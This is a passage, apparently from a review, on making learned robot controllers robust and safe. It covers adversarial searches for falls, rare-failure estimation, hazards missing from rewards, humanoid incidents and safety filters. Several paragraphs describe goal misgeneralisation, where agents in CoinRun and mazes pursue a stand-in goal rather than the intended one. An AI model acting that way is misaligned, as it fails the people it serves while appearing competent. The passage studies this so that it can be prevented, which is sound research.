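| Worst 5% | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Training on only the worst 10% of runs lowered the average return by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, from a level that suggests a fall to one that doesn't. The 5th percentile stayed well below 2,500, so at least one run in 20 probably still ended in a fall. Training on only the worst 5% lowered the average further for almost no gain, perhaps because it left only 12 runs for each update.

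In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass during training and varied it afterwards. The policy worked over a broad range of masses, but the range was narrower than when they also varied the mass during training.

### How much performance caution costs

Critics argue that these methods make robots too cautious. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may choose actions that are safe in all of them, and so be conservative even on the robot that the simulator models best. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) add that any level of caution chosen in advance will probably be wrong, because nobody knows what conditions the robot will meet. A policy cautious enough for rocky ground may be needlessly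 slow on a flat floor.

In simulated tests, the loss has usually been small. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduced RAMU, a method that collects data in one simulated world and creates imagined ones by stretching or shrinking each observed change of state by up to 20%. It ranks five imagined outcomes and gives the worst ones more weight. With the settings in the paper's main test, the worst outcome gets about 46% of the weight and the best about 6%. The paper proves that this is equivalent to planning for the least favourable reweighting of the imagined worlds, within limits set by the weights.

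The tests ran policies on five simulated tasks with altered physics. Each 1,000-step episode had a budget of 100 unsafe steps. The table gives rewards and costs relative to constrained training in a single world.

| Training | Share of tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single world | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation over the parameter varied in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
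| Domain randomisation over a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU with more weight on bad outcomes | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Learned adversary that sometimes takes over the actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation over the right parameter earned the most reward, but RAMU stayed within the limit of 100 unsafe steps slightly more often and took far fewer unsafe steps on average. Randomising the wrong parameter was barely better than not randomising. Even the safest method exceeded this generous limit in 18% of tests.

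*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a method that plans for the worst individual model. The worst-case method stayed within the safety budget in 87% of test environments, compared with 80% for RAMU, but earned slightly less reward.

A more recent method, from *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), predicts in which training worlds the policy will perform poorly and trains on those more often. In a simulated lunar lander with varying engine strength, it raised the average return in the worst cases by over 40% compared with ordinary training for average return, while its overall average remained competitive.

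Zeng and Dixit choose the level of caution during deployment. They train several policies for the Unitree Go2, each with a different α, to maximise average return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a threshold. On the robot, a selection program runs every policy once, then increasingly often runs the one with the highest estimated return, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. It settled on the best policy for an unfamiliar terrain within two minutes. In simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions, their risk-aware training achieved nearly twice the average and worst-case returns of ordinary PPO.

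This addresses the complaint about slow robots better than it addresses safety. The selection program has to run the least cautious policy on the real terrain to measure its performance, and a fall during that trial counts only as a low return.

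## Failures that random sampling misses

A policy trained on the worst tenth of its simulated runs can learn only from failures that occur in those runs. Some falls happen only after a particular sequence of small disturbances, each timed to the robot's motion, and random sampling almost never produces one. Researchers therefore train a second program to search for such sequences.

### Why random pushes rarely add up

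Suppose a robot falls only if ten pushes in a row all come within 45 degrees of the direction that would unbalance it most at that moment. A push in a random direction does this a quarter of the time. If the pushes are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

At five pushes a second, a 20-second trial has 100 pushes, so the run of ten could start at any of 91 points. The chance of a fall in one trial is at most about 1 in 11,500, so a team that runs 1,000 trials has at most an 8% chance of seeing a fall. If each push must also be in the upper half of the strength range, the chance per trial drops to about 1 in 12 million.

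Training pushes are often too far apart to form a sequence. The LeggedGym-Ex guide suggests one push every 15 seconds, which usually gives the robot time to recover before the next.

### Four push tests and a learned attack

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared random pushes with chosen ones on a basic walking policy for a simulated ANYmal. The policy had no memory and no view of the terrain, and it had to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The pushes acted on the robot's body, with a limit of 100 N along each horizontal axis. For a 50 kg robot, 100 N is about a fifth of its weight. The team ran four standard tests:

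- a constant push, chosen at random
- a new random push every two seconds
- a push at full strength in a new random direction every two seconds
- a single random push lasting 0.2 seconds.

None of them caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The team then trained an adversary, a second policy that chooses the pushes, under the same force limit:

1. The program freezes the walking policy, so that only the adversary learns.
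2. At every step, the adversary receives the same readings as the walking policy and chooses a push.
3. It loses a point for each step on which the robot stays up. It earns extra reward when the robot tilts, shakes or exceeds its torque limits, which guides it towards a fall before it has ever caused one.
4. PPO updates the adversary, and the process returns to step 2.

The trained adversary toppled the robot every time. The outputs of such adversaries tend to jump between the extremes of their range, which real disturbances rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty that makes the output change smoothly.

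The team also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot. Each had five minutes to try, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded. For a fairer comparison, the team then trained another adversary without joint readings and limited it to five changes a second. It toppled the robot in 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.0 to 11.5 seconds for the three volunteers. Five minutes is little time to learn a new skill, though engineers who test a policy by hand may not spend much longer on any one weakness.

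*SafeMind* (2026) still used fixed tests. It subjected a controller for four-legged robots to four disturbances, including a 50 N push and a sudden loss of friction, 200 times each without a failure, and concludes that the controller can absorb unexpected disturbances. The results support a failure rate below about 1.5% for each of the four, but the basic ANYmal policy had also passed every fixed test before the adversary toppled it.

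### A controller proven in the field

The second target, a policy with memory and a scan of the terrain, was much harder. The winning team had used this policy in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, and Shi and colleagues describe its real-world failures as rare.

The adversary could change the velocity commands, within 0.5 metres per second in each horizontal direction and 0.5 radians per second of turning. It could also add an error of up to 3 degrees to each of the robot's three orientation angles and, in simulation, apply forces of up to 15 N to the feet. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from zero to the maximum took at least 0.2 seconds.

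No single kind of disturbance could topple the robot within these limits, but every combination of two or three could. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall there.

On a real ANYmal, the team used only false orientation readings and changed commands, because they couldn't reproduce the foot forces accurately. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, as it had in simulation, and the team stopped the run before it hit the floor. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees or less, the attack failed both in simulation and on the robot. The test shows that the weakness exists on the real robot, but the team gives no trial count for the hardware attack, so its reliability is unknown.

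### Attacking a policy trained with random pushes

Shi and colleagues tested whether domain randomisation protects a simulated robot against pushes. They trained one policy with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second, and another without them. They then trained an adversary against each policy and reduced the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed up.

The policy trained with random forces withstood larger pushes than the other policy, so randomisation helped. But it still failed against an adversary limited to 100 N, the same limit used in its training. The randomisation range had covered each push in the attack, but not the order of the pushes.

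The same method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that used a conventional controller, which plans each movement from a model of the robot, so the weakness isn't specific to learned policies.

### Repairing the policy and attacking again

Attacks can also be used as training data. Shi and colleagues trained the competition policy further in simulation, with a 5% chance of adversarial attacks replacing the usual random disturbances. They kept this chance low because frequent attacks can make a policy too cautious.

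They then trained new adversaries against the repaired policy. None succeeded, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also stayed up under these attacks while an operator pushed it. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original policy but kept it with the repaired one.

The repair had little effect on normal walking. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and stones, the average error in following the commanded velocity changed by at most 0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by up to 0.42 N·m on two terrains and fell by up to 1.76 N·m on the other two.

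A repair may fix only the weakness that the adversary found. In an experiment with the basic policy, the team first let the adversary push the robot towards one side only, and trained the policy to withstand those pushes. A second adversary, which could push either way, toppled the robot mainly by pushing it towards the other side. In a similar experiment, a second repair made the policy much more resistant to pushes from either side.

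### Training against an adversary from the start

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had already made an adversary part of training. Their program updates the policy while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary while the policy stays fixed, and repeats. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's reward:

max over π: min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

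where ν is the adversary. Worst-case training over fixed parameters looks for the worst friction or mass, whereas this adversary can choose a new force at every step. One simulated task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it.

Pinto and colleagues tested five simulated tasks and no real robot. Without disturbances, their best adversarially trained policies scored higher than ordinary ones on two tasks (5,854 against 5,418 for a two-legged walker, for example) and about the same on the other three. They also coped better with changed masses and friction, although training had varied neither. The ordinary policies had trained without disturbances, so the study doesn't show that training against an adversary is better than domain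 randomisation. The limit on the adversary's force also needs to be set carefully, because too much force makes the task impossible.

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has since made the missing comparison between random disturbances and learned attacks with the same limits. The policies were trained for the Unitree G1 humanoid. The adversary could disturb the sensor readings, actions, motor gains and torques, but was penalised for each step on which it intervened. It learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack when the robot was about to climb stairs. The table gives success rates in simulation.

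| Training | Under random disturbances | Under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned attacks | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The last two policies would have scored within three points of each other in a test that used only random disturbances. The 95.7% may be too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained a fresh adversary against the final policy.

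On the real G1, each policy from the last two rows had 20 trials on each type of terrain: slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in 64 of its 100 trials, and the one trained against the adversary succeeded in 90. The difference was largest on stairs, where their success rates were 45% and 85%. The domain-randomised policy often tripped where two pieces of terrain met, on ridges too thin for its terrain map to detect.

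Training against an adversary that intervened at every step was less useful. At higher attack strengths, the policy became so cautious that it did worse on undisturbed ground than the policy trained with domain randomisation.

### Are such sequences too unlikely to matter?

Shi and colleagues measured the error in the robot's own estimate of its orientation to answer the objection that an attack may produce a fall that will never happen in reality, since nobody is likely to feed a robot false orientation readings fifty times a second. They compared the estimate with motion-capture data as the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3 degrees, and they note that errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground.

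This shows that errors of the required size occur, but not that they will occur in the required order while an operator sends the wrong commands. Shi and colleagues call the risk non-negligible but do not estimate its probability.

The calculation with ten pushes probably underestimates how often falls happen, because it treats disturbances as independent. On a real robot, a slipping foot can unbalance the body and worsen the orientation estimate at the same moment, and an alarmed operator may then jerk the joystick. *SafeFall* (2025), which studied humanoid falls on hardware, reports that falls typically have several simultaneous causes, such as sensor drift together with an outside force, or a foot slipping during a control delay.

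The improvements on real robots are better evidence that the attacks matter. Training against the attacks helped ANYmal on a wet board and the G1 on grass and gravel, even though neither robot was under attack there.

A search for failures can also consider how likely each one is. Adaptive stress testing, as *ROBOGATE* (2026) describes it, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. Engineers can then decide whether that sequence is plausible enough to justify fixing the controller.

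### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that the controller has a weakness, at least in the simulator, but a failed search is only weak evidence that it has none, because a different adversary might have succeeded.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own attacks failed. When they rewarded the adversary with the negative of the walking reward, as Pinto and colleagues had, it never toppled the robot. Because a fall ended the episode, and with it the penalties for bad walking, the adversary scored better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. Attacks on the competition policy that used only commands or only orientation errors also failed. A team that had tried only these attacks could have declared the policy robust.

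Each successful run also tends to find only one kind of attack. When Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward, they found other failures, including the body hitting a front leg and a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. The repaired policy's resistance to new attacks is therefore encouraging but limited evidence of its robustness. None of the adversaries disturbed the policy's 208 measurements of terrain height, which the team expects to be vulnerable as well.

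A run of random trials without a fall puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but even a thousand adversarial attacks without a fall do not, because their disturbances aren't sampled at random.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is, and measuring that by random sampling can take many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated Unitree Go2 fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs on varied terrain, or once in roughly 2,800. A failure rate estimated from k failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, or about 280,000 runs.

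Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the excess. If condition s has probability P(s) in normal use and q(s) in the test, the estimate from n runs is

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ fᵢ P(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot falls on 30% of oily floors and never on other floors, and one floor in 1,000 is oily. The true rate is 3 falls in 10,000 runs. If 500 of 1,000 test runs use an oily floor, about 150 runs end in a fall. Each fall is weighted by the true share of oily floors divided by their share in the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated fall rate is therefore 150 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0003, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 7.5% of its value, and random sampling would need about 590,000 runs to be as precise.

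It is hard to know which conditions are dangerous. If the robot also falls on wet leaves and the test almost never includes them, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. Long sequences are also a problem because the correction weight for a sequence is the product of the weights at every step, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. In a test on a real robot arm, He and colleagues ran 50 trials, but the weights were so uneven that the trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones.

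*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses the problem with long sequences by choosing each disturbance according to the system's current state. On four test systems, this method estimated the probability of failure more accurately than random sampling or earlier forms of importance sampling.

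Rare failures are also hard to reduce with more random training. For the simulated Go2, He and colleagues trained a network to predict which terrain would cause a failure. Over three rounds of further training on randomly chosen terrain, the failure rate never fell below 3.57 in 10,000, compared with 3.58 at the start. The rate fell to 2.48 in 10,000 with terrain selected using the network and a switch that used the newly trained policy only in risky situations. The two procedures also differed in their training settings, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference.

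### Searching for many kinds of failure

An adversary that always finds the same fall is of limited use to testers. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, instead built a collection of terrains that make a controller fail in different ways. Their program sorts terrains by the mix of errors they cause, such as stumbles, hard footfalls and wrong headings, and keeps the most difficult terrain of each kind. It runs the robot 20 times on every terrain and favours terrains that cause the same errors each time.

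In about eight hours, the search produced 930 simulated terrains for Cassie, a two-legged robot. The robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once on 598 of them. One terrain showed that the controller always veered to one side on a narrow platform of a particular width. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues hadn't expected this, and point out that hand-built test terrains might never have included that width.

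Directed search can also help when a team can run only a few trials. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) starts with ten random tests of a four-legged robot and uses the results to choose 20 more. Together, these tests found a wider variety of failures than 30 random tests did, though the comparison averages only two repetitions.

In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict future unsafe events, such as steep tilts and knocks to the legs. The training program then repeats the terrains and random disturbances with the worst predictions more often. On real ANYmal robots, which are made by the team's employer, ANYbotics, this reduced lower-leg collisions by 63% compared with a method that selects training conditions by how fast the policy is improving. Collisions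 fell in all three pairs of training runs. However, the program can repeat a disturbance only after random sampling has produced it, so it makes better use of rare failures but doesn't search for new sequences.

All of these searches need a simulator in which the robot can fail. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators trained on 10,000 recorded moments of an ANYmal walking, none of which was a fall. Policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in these simulators, but in all 80 episodes of a physics-based test. Even a thorough adversarial search of the learned simulators would have found almost no failures.

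## Hazards missing from the simulator or the objective

An adversarial search can't find a collision with a person in a simulator that contains no people. Closing the reality gap doesn't solve this problem, because if a policy transferred perfectly, the robot would do exactly what it did in simulation, including anything harmful that the reward and cost functions left out.

### An arm that delivers cups

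Suppose a robot arm has to carry cups one metre across a workbench. It earns 10 points for each delivery and loses one point per second. At a speed of v metres per second, and ignoring the time spent speeding up and slowing down, a delivery earns

10 − 1/v

Moving at the arm's top speed of 2 m/s earns 9.5 points, while moving at 0.25 m/s earns 6, so training favours top speed. The team randomises the cup's mass, the motor strength and the friction between gripper and cup, and the policy learns a grip that holds every cup at 2 m/s.

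The policy transfers perfectly to the real arm, and every cup arrives. But a person working at the same bench reaches across the arm's path during one delivery in 200. At 1,000 deliveries a day, this happens five times a day, each time with the arm moving at 2 m/s. If the moving parts have a mass of 5 kg, they carry 10 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with about 0.16 joules at 0.25 m/s. Training on other friction values would have changed how the arm holds the cup, but it would not have rewarded slowing down near a person, because no simulated world contained one.

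If the policy receives only joint angles and a target position, the person has no effect on its actions. A camera would add the person to the policy's input, but training has not determined how the policy responds, so the arm might slow down, swerve or carry on.

Three different omissions could lead to the same blow:

- **Missing hazard:** no simulated world contains a person. In the same way, a simulated glass that can't break gives the policy no reason to handle it gently.
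- **Unpenalised hazard:** the simulator includes people, but neither the reward nor the cost counts contact with them.
- **Stand-in goal:** training penalises contact, but every simulated person wears blue overalls, and the policy learns to avoid blue.

### Harm that costs nothing

Suppose the team adds simulated hands to the arm's path. Steering around a hand takes an extra half second and loses half a point, while pushing it aside loses nothing, so the policy learns to push. A penalty of 0.3 points per contact would not change this, because avoiding the hand would still lose more points than hitting it. A limit on contacts, kept separate from the reward, stops the policy from trading contacts for speed. But if the limit applies to the average across simulated worlds, the policy can still concentrate the contacts in a few of them.

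The team also has to choose what the cost measures. A cost of 1 per contact treats a touch at 0.1 m/s the same as a blow at 2 m/s, which has 400 times the energy. As and colleagues avoided this problem with their race car by making the cost equal to the car's kinetic energy. That cost would still miss an arm spilling hot coffee on someone without touching them.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robot policies complete a task unsafely. It used 200 simulated household tasks built for the study, each with a safety specification separate from its goal. A policy might break the specification by spilling something, tipping something over, colliding, or doing steps in the wrong order. A program checks the specification at every step, using the simulator's physical state, and never intervenes. Between 6% and 21% of successful runs broke the specification.

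Inactivity can also make a policy look safe. Before further training, the policies seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but they often never touched a relevant object. When they did, they broke the specification in 30% to 54% of runs. The team then trained the policies on demonstrations that had passed the same safety check. One policy, π0.5, then engaged with the task in 84% of runs, up from 41%, and its violation rate in those runs fell from 54% to 21%. Across all the retrained policies, the rate was still 21% to 42%, and adding more of the same demonstrations did not eliminate the remaining violations. This may be because copying safe demonstrations never penalises an unsafe action.

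These policies learn mainly by imitation and act on camera images and written instructions, so the percentages don't apply to policies trained by domain randomisation. The failures also appeared on a real Franka arm, although simulated and real results agreed only partly.

### A stand-in for the intended goal

A policy can also go wrong when the simulator contains the hazard and the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy stays competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. Their experiments used simulated agents in video games and mazes, not robots.

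In the game CoinRun, an agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. A program generates the levels, so the obstacles vary widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, running right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin. To check this explanation, the researchers made the wall at the end passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't heading for the wall either.

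In another test, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The team then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered. Similarly, the arm that avoids blue overalls may have learned to avoid the clothing rather than the person, which would show only when someone in other clothes reached across the bench.

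An agent can also hit the coin by accident, so the error is easy to underestimate. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right collected it in 59.13% of test levels, slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that only moved right and jumped at random.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward by how the policy scores on its training reward. A policy can score highly while causing a harm that the reward leaves out, but a policy that pursues a stand-in goal scores poorly once that goal and the real one diverge. A team can therefore learn something about the cause of an unsafe run by computing the run's training reward, if the team can measure that reward outside the simulator.

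More varied training reduced the error only when it varied the relevant feature. The obstacles in CoinRun already differed from level to level, and this didn't help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. A maze agent needed more variation. It had learned to go to the corner where the cheese always was, and it kept relying on location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region. For the cup-carrying arm, randomising friction is like varying the obstacles, because it doesn't break the link between people and blue overalls in training.

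### How often the goals must diverge in training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues later tested domain randomisation directly in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They first calculate how much return a policy can lose by pursuing the stand-in instead of the intended goal. If the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the stand-in perfectly loses at most 1 in training worlds where the two goals call for different behaviour, and nothing in the others. If the first kind makes up a share α of the training worlds, the policy's average return is at most α below the best possible.

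In practice, training stops somewhat short of the best average. If it stops within ε of that average and α is no larger than ε, it may produce a policy that pursues the stand-in. With α at 1%, such a policy loses at most 0.01 on average, which a team could easily overlook. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

The experiments used a simulated mouse in small grid mazes, where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With domain randomisation, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The figure was similar in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so there is no single safe share to aim for, and nobody has measured one for a robot.

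Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on worlds with high regret instead. Regret is a policy's shortfall from the best possible return in a world, the same gap that Chen and colleagues bound for the real robot. A second program looks for these worlds and uses them more often. Unlike worst-case training on return, this doesn't get stuck on a world where every policy does badly, because regret there is low. When 1% of mazes had the cheese away from the corner, all the regret-based methods they tested learned to find it.

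Regret is hard to calculate because the best possible return is rarely known. In the task with keys and chests, one regret-based method relied on poor estimates of regret and did worse than domain randomisation.

In theory, a policy whose regret is at most ε in every world is also within ε of the best return under any mixture of those worlds. The guarantee covers only worlds the simulator can produce, and it assumes the reward is right in all of them. If none of these worlds contains a person, training on regret protects people no better than domain randomisation does.

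### Skills that carry a false assumption

In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of research on safety in robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy that keeps its success rate on the real robot "may still transfer an invalid safety assumption". For example, a robot might place objects accurately but exceed its force limits, avoid collisions but lose the margin it needs to recover from an error, or complete the task while its safety interventions come too late.

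The force example is easy to reproduce with numbers. Suppose that the policy, to make sure a cup is resting on the bench, pushes 2 mm beyond the point of contact. If the arm and bench give way like a spring with stiffness k, the force is

F = k × 2 mm

The force is 10 newtons at the simulated stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre, but 40 newtons if the real stiffness is 20. The cup ends up in the same place either way, so the difference doesn't affect the success rate. One test method in the review would detect it, because it counts a run as failed if the force stays above 30 newtons for three consecutive steps.

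Randomising the stiffness would have helped only if the reward or cost also counted force. Otherwise, pressing with 40 newtons scores the same as pressing with 10, so training does not favour a gentler press in any of the simulated worlds.

The three examples in the review are hypothetical, and the review doesn't estimate how often such failures happen. But the successful runs that broke a safety specification in *ManiGuard* are direct evidence that a robot can complete its task unsafely. Kim and colleagues recommend recording each run as a safe success, an unsafe success, a safe failure or an unsafe failure. An arm that stops for a hand and never delivers its cup has failed safely, but an ordinary success rate would rank that run below a delivery that narrowly missed the hand.

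### Two incidents with humanoids

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a public show in Xinjiang, China. According to the AI Incident Database, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and was performing martial-arts movements near children without clear barriers. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy was not seriously injured and that his mother criticised the staff for responding slowly. According to the database, the exact cause of the kick was not established, so it is unclear whether a learned policy, a scripted routine or a human operator was responsible.

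In Macau in March 2026, a woman looking at her phone suddenly noticed a humanoid robot behind her. She felt unwell and needed hospital treatment, though the robot never touched her, according to the police statement in CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot*. The man operating the robot said he was conducting a test.

The incidents show two kinds of harm that an objective for walking or dancing would normally leave out, though neither incident is evidence about domain randomisation. A penalty for collisions would have counted the kick if the simulator contained spectators, but it would have been zero throughout the incident in Macau. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, notes that safety also depends on how safe people feel, but finds that most of the research concentrates on physical safety.

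### Simulating the missing hazards

Engineers can add people and fragile objects to the simulator. They can randomise a person's height, clothing, walking speed and reach, and penalise contact according to its force. This is a good remedy for hazards that the team has identified.

*SafeLoop* (2026) gives some evidence that a hazard response learned in simulation can work on real robots. A risk predictor network reduces the camera images to four kinds of risk information. When a hazard is developing, a second network, the decider, uses this to send the robot back to an earlier safe position, and the ordinary policy then tries again. The decider was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation and ran unchanged on two real arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, with no loss of task success.

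The risk predictor needed further training on labelled real images, so only the decider transferred without real data. Each task had 25 runs, too few to draw conclusions about rare hazards. The tasks involved household objects, and protecting a person is harder.

A simulated person moves only in ways that someone has programmed or recorded. Randomising walking speed doesn't produce a child who ducks under a barrier or a bystander who steps backwards while filming. People also react to the robot. Someone startled by a fast arm may pull back or stumble into its path, and engineers can't safely stage the most dangerous reactions to collect data on them. A model of the person that omits these reactions has another structural mismatch, which wider randomisation ranges won't fix. Injury is also difficult to model, because a force that is harmless to a forearm can damage an eye.

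How often people appear in the simulation also matters. If someone reaches across the bench in only 1% of simulated deliveries, a policy that ignores people may lose very little average return. The team can include people far more often than they appear in reality, or add a separate penalty for contact with them.

Engineers must identify a hazard before they can include it in the simulator or the objective. Safety standards require a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong in the robot's real working environment.

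## Protective layers and safety standards

A learned policy may respond badly when a person reaches into the robot's path, even if a hazard analysis has identified that risk. Engineers therefore add components that restrict or override the policy's actions. Each of these protective layers depends on its own assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

### Limits on speed and force

The simplest layer is a fixed limit that applies regardless of the policy's output. Capping the cup-carrying arm at 0.25 m/s instead of 2 m/s makes any collision much weaker and shortens the stopping distance. If the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react after a sensor detects a hand, then brakes at 10 m/s², it travels another 40 cm from 2 m/s but less than 3 cm from 0.25 m/s.

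A speed limit doesn't prevent every injury, because a slow-moving arm can still crush a hand against a bench. Engineers can also limit force, but only where the robot can measure or estimate it, and a force sensor in the wrist doesn't detect the elbow hitting someone.

The acceptable force also depends on the part of the body, and the reference data are being revised. *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a new document on biomechanical thresholds for contact with robots. Work on it began in June 2025, and the previous edition dates from 2016.

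Limits can also create a new difference between simulation and reality. If a legged robot learned in simulation to catch itself by swinging a leg quickly, a joint speed limit applied only to the real robot could make it fall. The team can avoid this by applying the same limits during training.

### One step of a safety filter

A fixed limit always applies, while a safety filter intervenes only when it classifies an action as unsafe. Suppose a four-legged robot is walking at 2 m/s towards a person 0.5 metres away. The filter checks ten actions a second. It uses an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s² and requires the robot to be able to stop at least 10 cm from the person.

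1. The policy proposes walking on at 2 m/s.
2. The filter predicts the outcome. After 0.1 seconds the robot would be 0.3 metres from the person. Braking from there would take 2² / (2 × 8) = 0.25 metres, so the robot would stop 5 cm away.
3. The filter compares this with the required 10 cm, and the action fails the check.
4. The filter replaces the action with immediate braking, which should stop the robot 25 cm from the person.

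One step earlier, at 0.7 metres, the same calculation predicted a gap of 25 cm, so the filter let the robot walk on.

If the floor is slippery and the robot can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs a full metre to stop but has only half a metre, so it hits the person at about 1.4 m/s. The filter carried out every step correctly but used the wrong braking rate in its prediction, so the reality gap is now in the filter instead of the policy.

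A required gap of 75 cm would have been just enough to prevent this collision. But it would also make the robot brake much earlier for every obstacle ahead, and choosing it would require knowing in advance how large the braking error could be.

Some filters correct an action smoothly instead of replacing it. A control barrier function is a number that stays positive while the robot is safe, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall. For distance to an obstacle, a simple version is

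approach speed ≤ k × (distance − margin)

With k = 2 per second and a margin of 0.1 metres, the robot may approach at 2 m/s when it is 1.1 metres away and at 0.8 m/s when it is 0.5 metres away, but it may not approach any closer than 0.1 metres. Following this rule from 2 m/s requires braking at up to 4 m/s², so the rule would fail on the same slippery floor.

*SEA-Nav* (2026) builds a barrier-function layer into a navigation policy for a four-legged robot and trains the policy in cluttered simulated rooms. The simulator slightly enlarges the collision shapes, which gives the real robot some extra clearance. This clearance can compensate for a small position error, but not for a braking distance four times longer than expected.

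Kim and colleagues describe runtime filters as rigorous tools for enforcing constraints "under modeled dynamics". They distinguish formal guarantees from statistical evidence and from test results. A proof about a filter is a formal guarantee for the modeled robot, so the team still needs measurements to show that the real robot behaves closely enough like the model.

### A learned filter in real rooms

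A robot navigating a room by camera has no simple formula for its distance from every obstacle. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to make the filter's prediction directly from images. A performance policy is trained to reach a target, a backup policy to avoid obstacles, and a safety network to estimate how close the robot will come to an obstacle.

The safety network learns a value Q for each observation o and action a:

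Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) g + γ max{ g, min over a′ of Q(o′, a′) }

Here g is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle, so it rises to zero at contact, and o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. Training raises γ from 0.8 towards 1. At γ = 1, Q is the highest value g will reach if the robot takes action a and then always acts as safely as possible.

If distances are in metres, a Q of −0.04 predicts that the robot will come within 4 cm of an obstacle even if the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. In the main tests, the backup policy took over whenever the predicted gap was less than 0.10.

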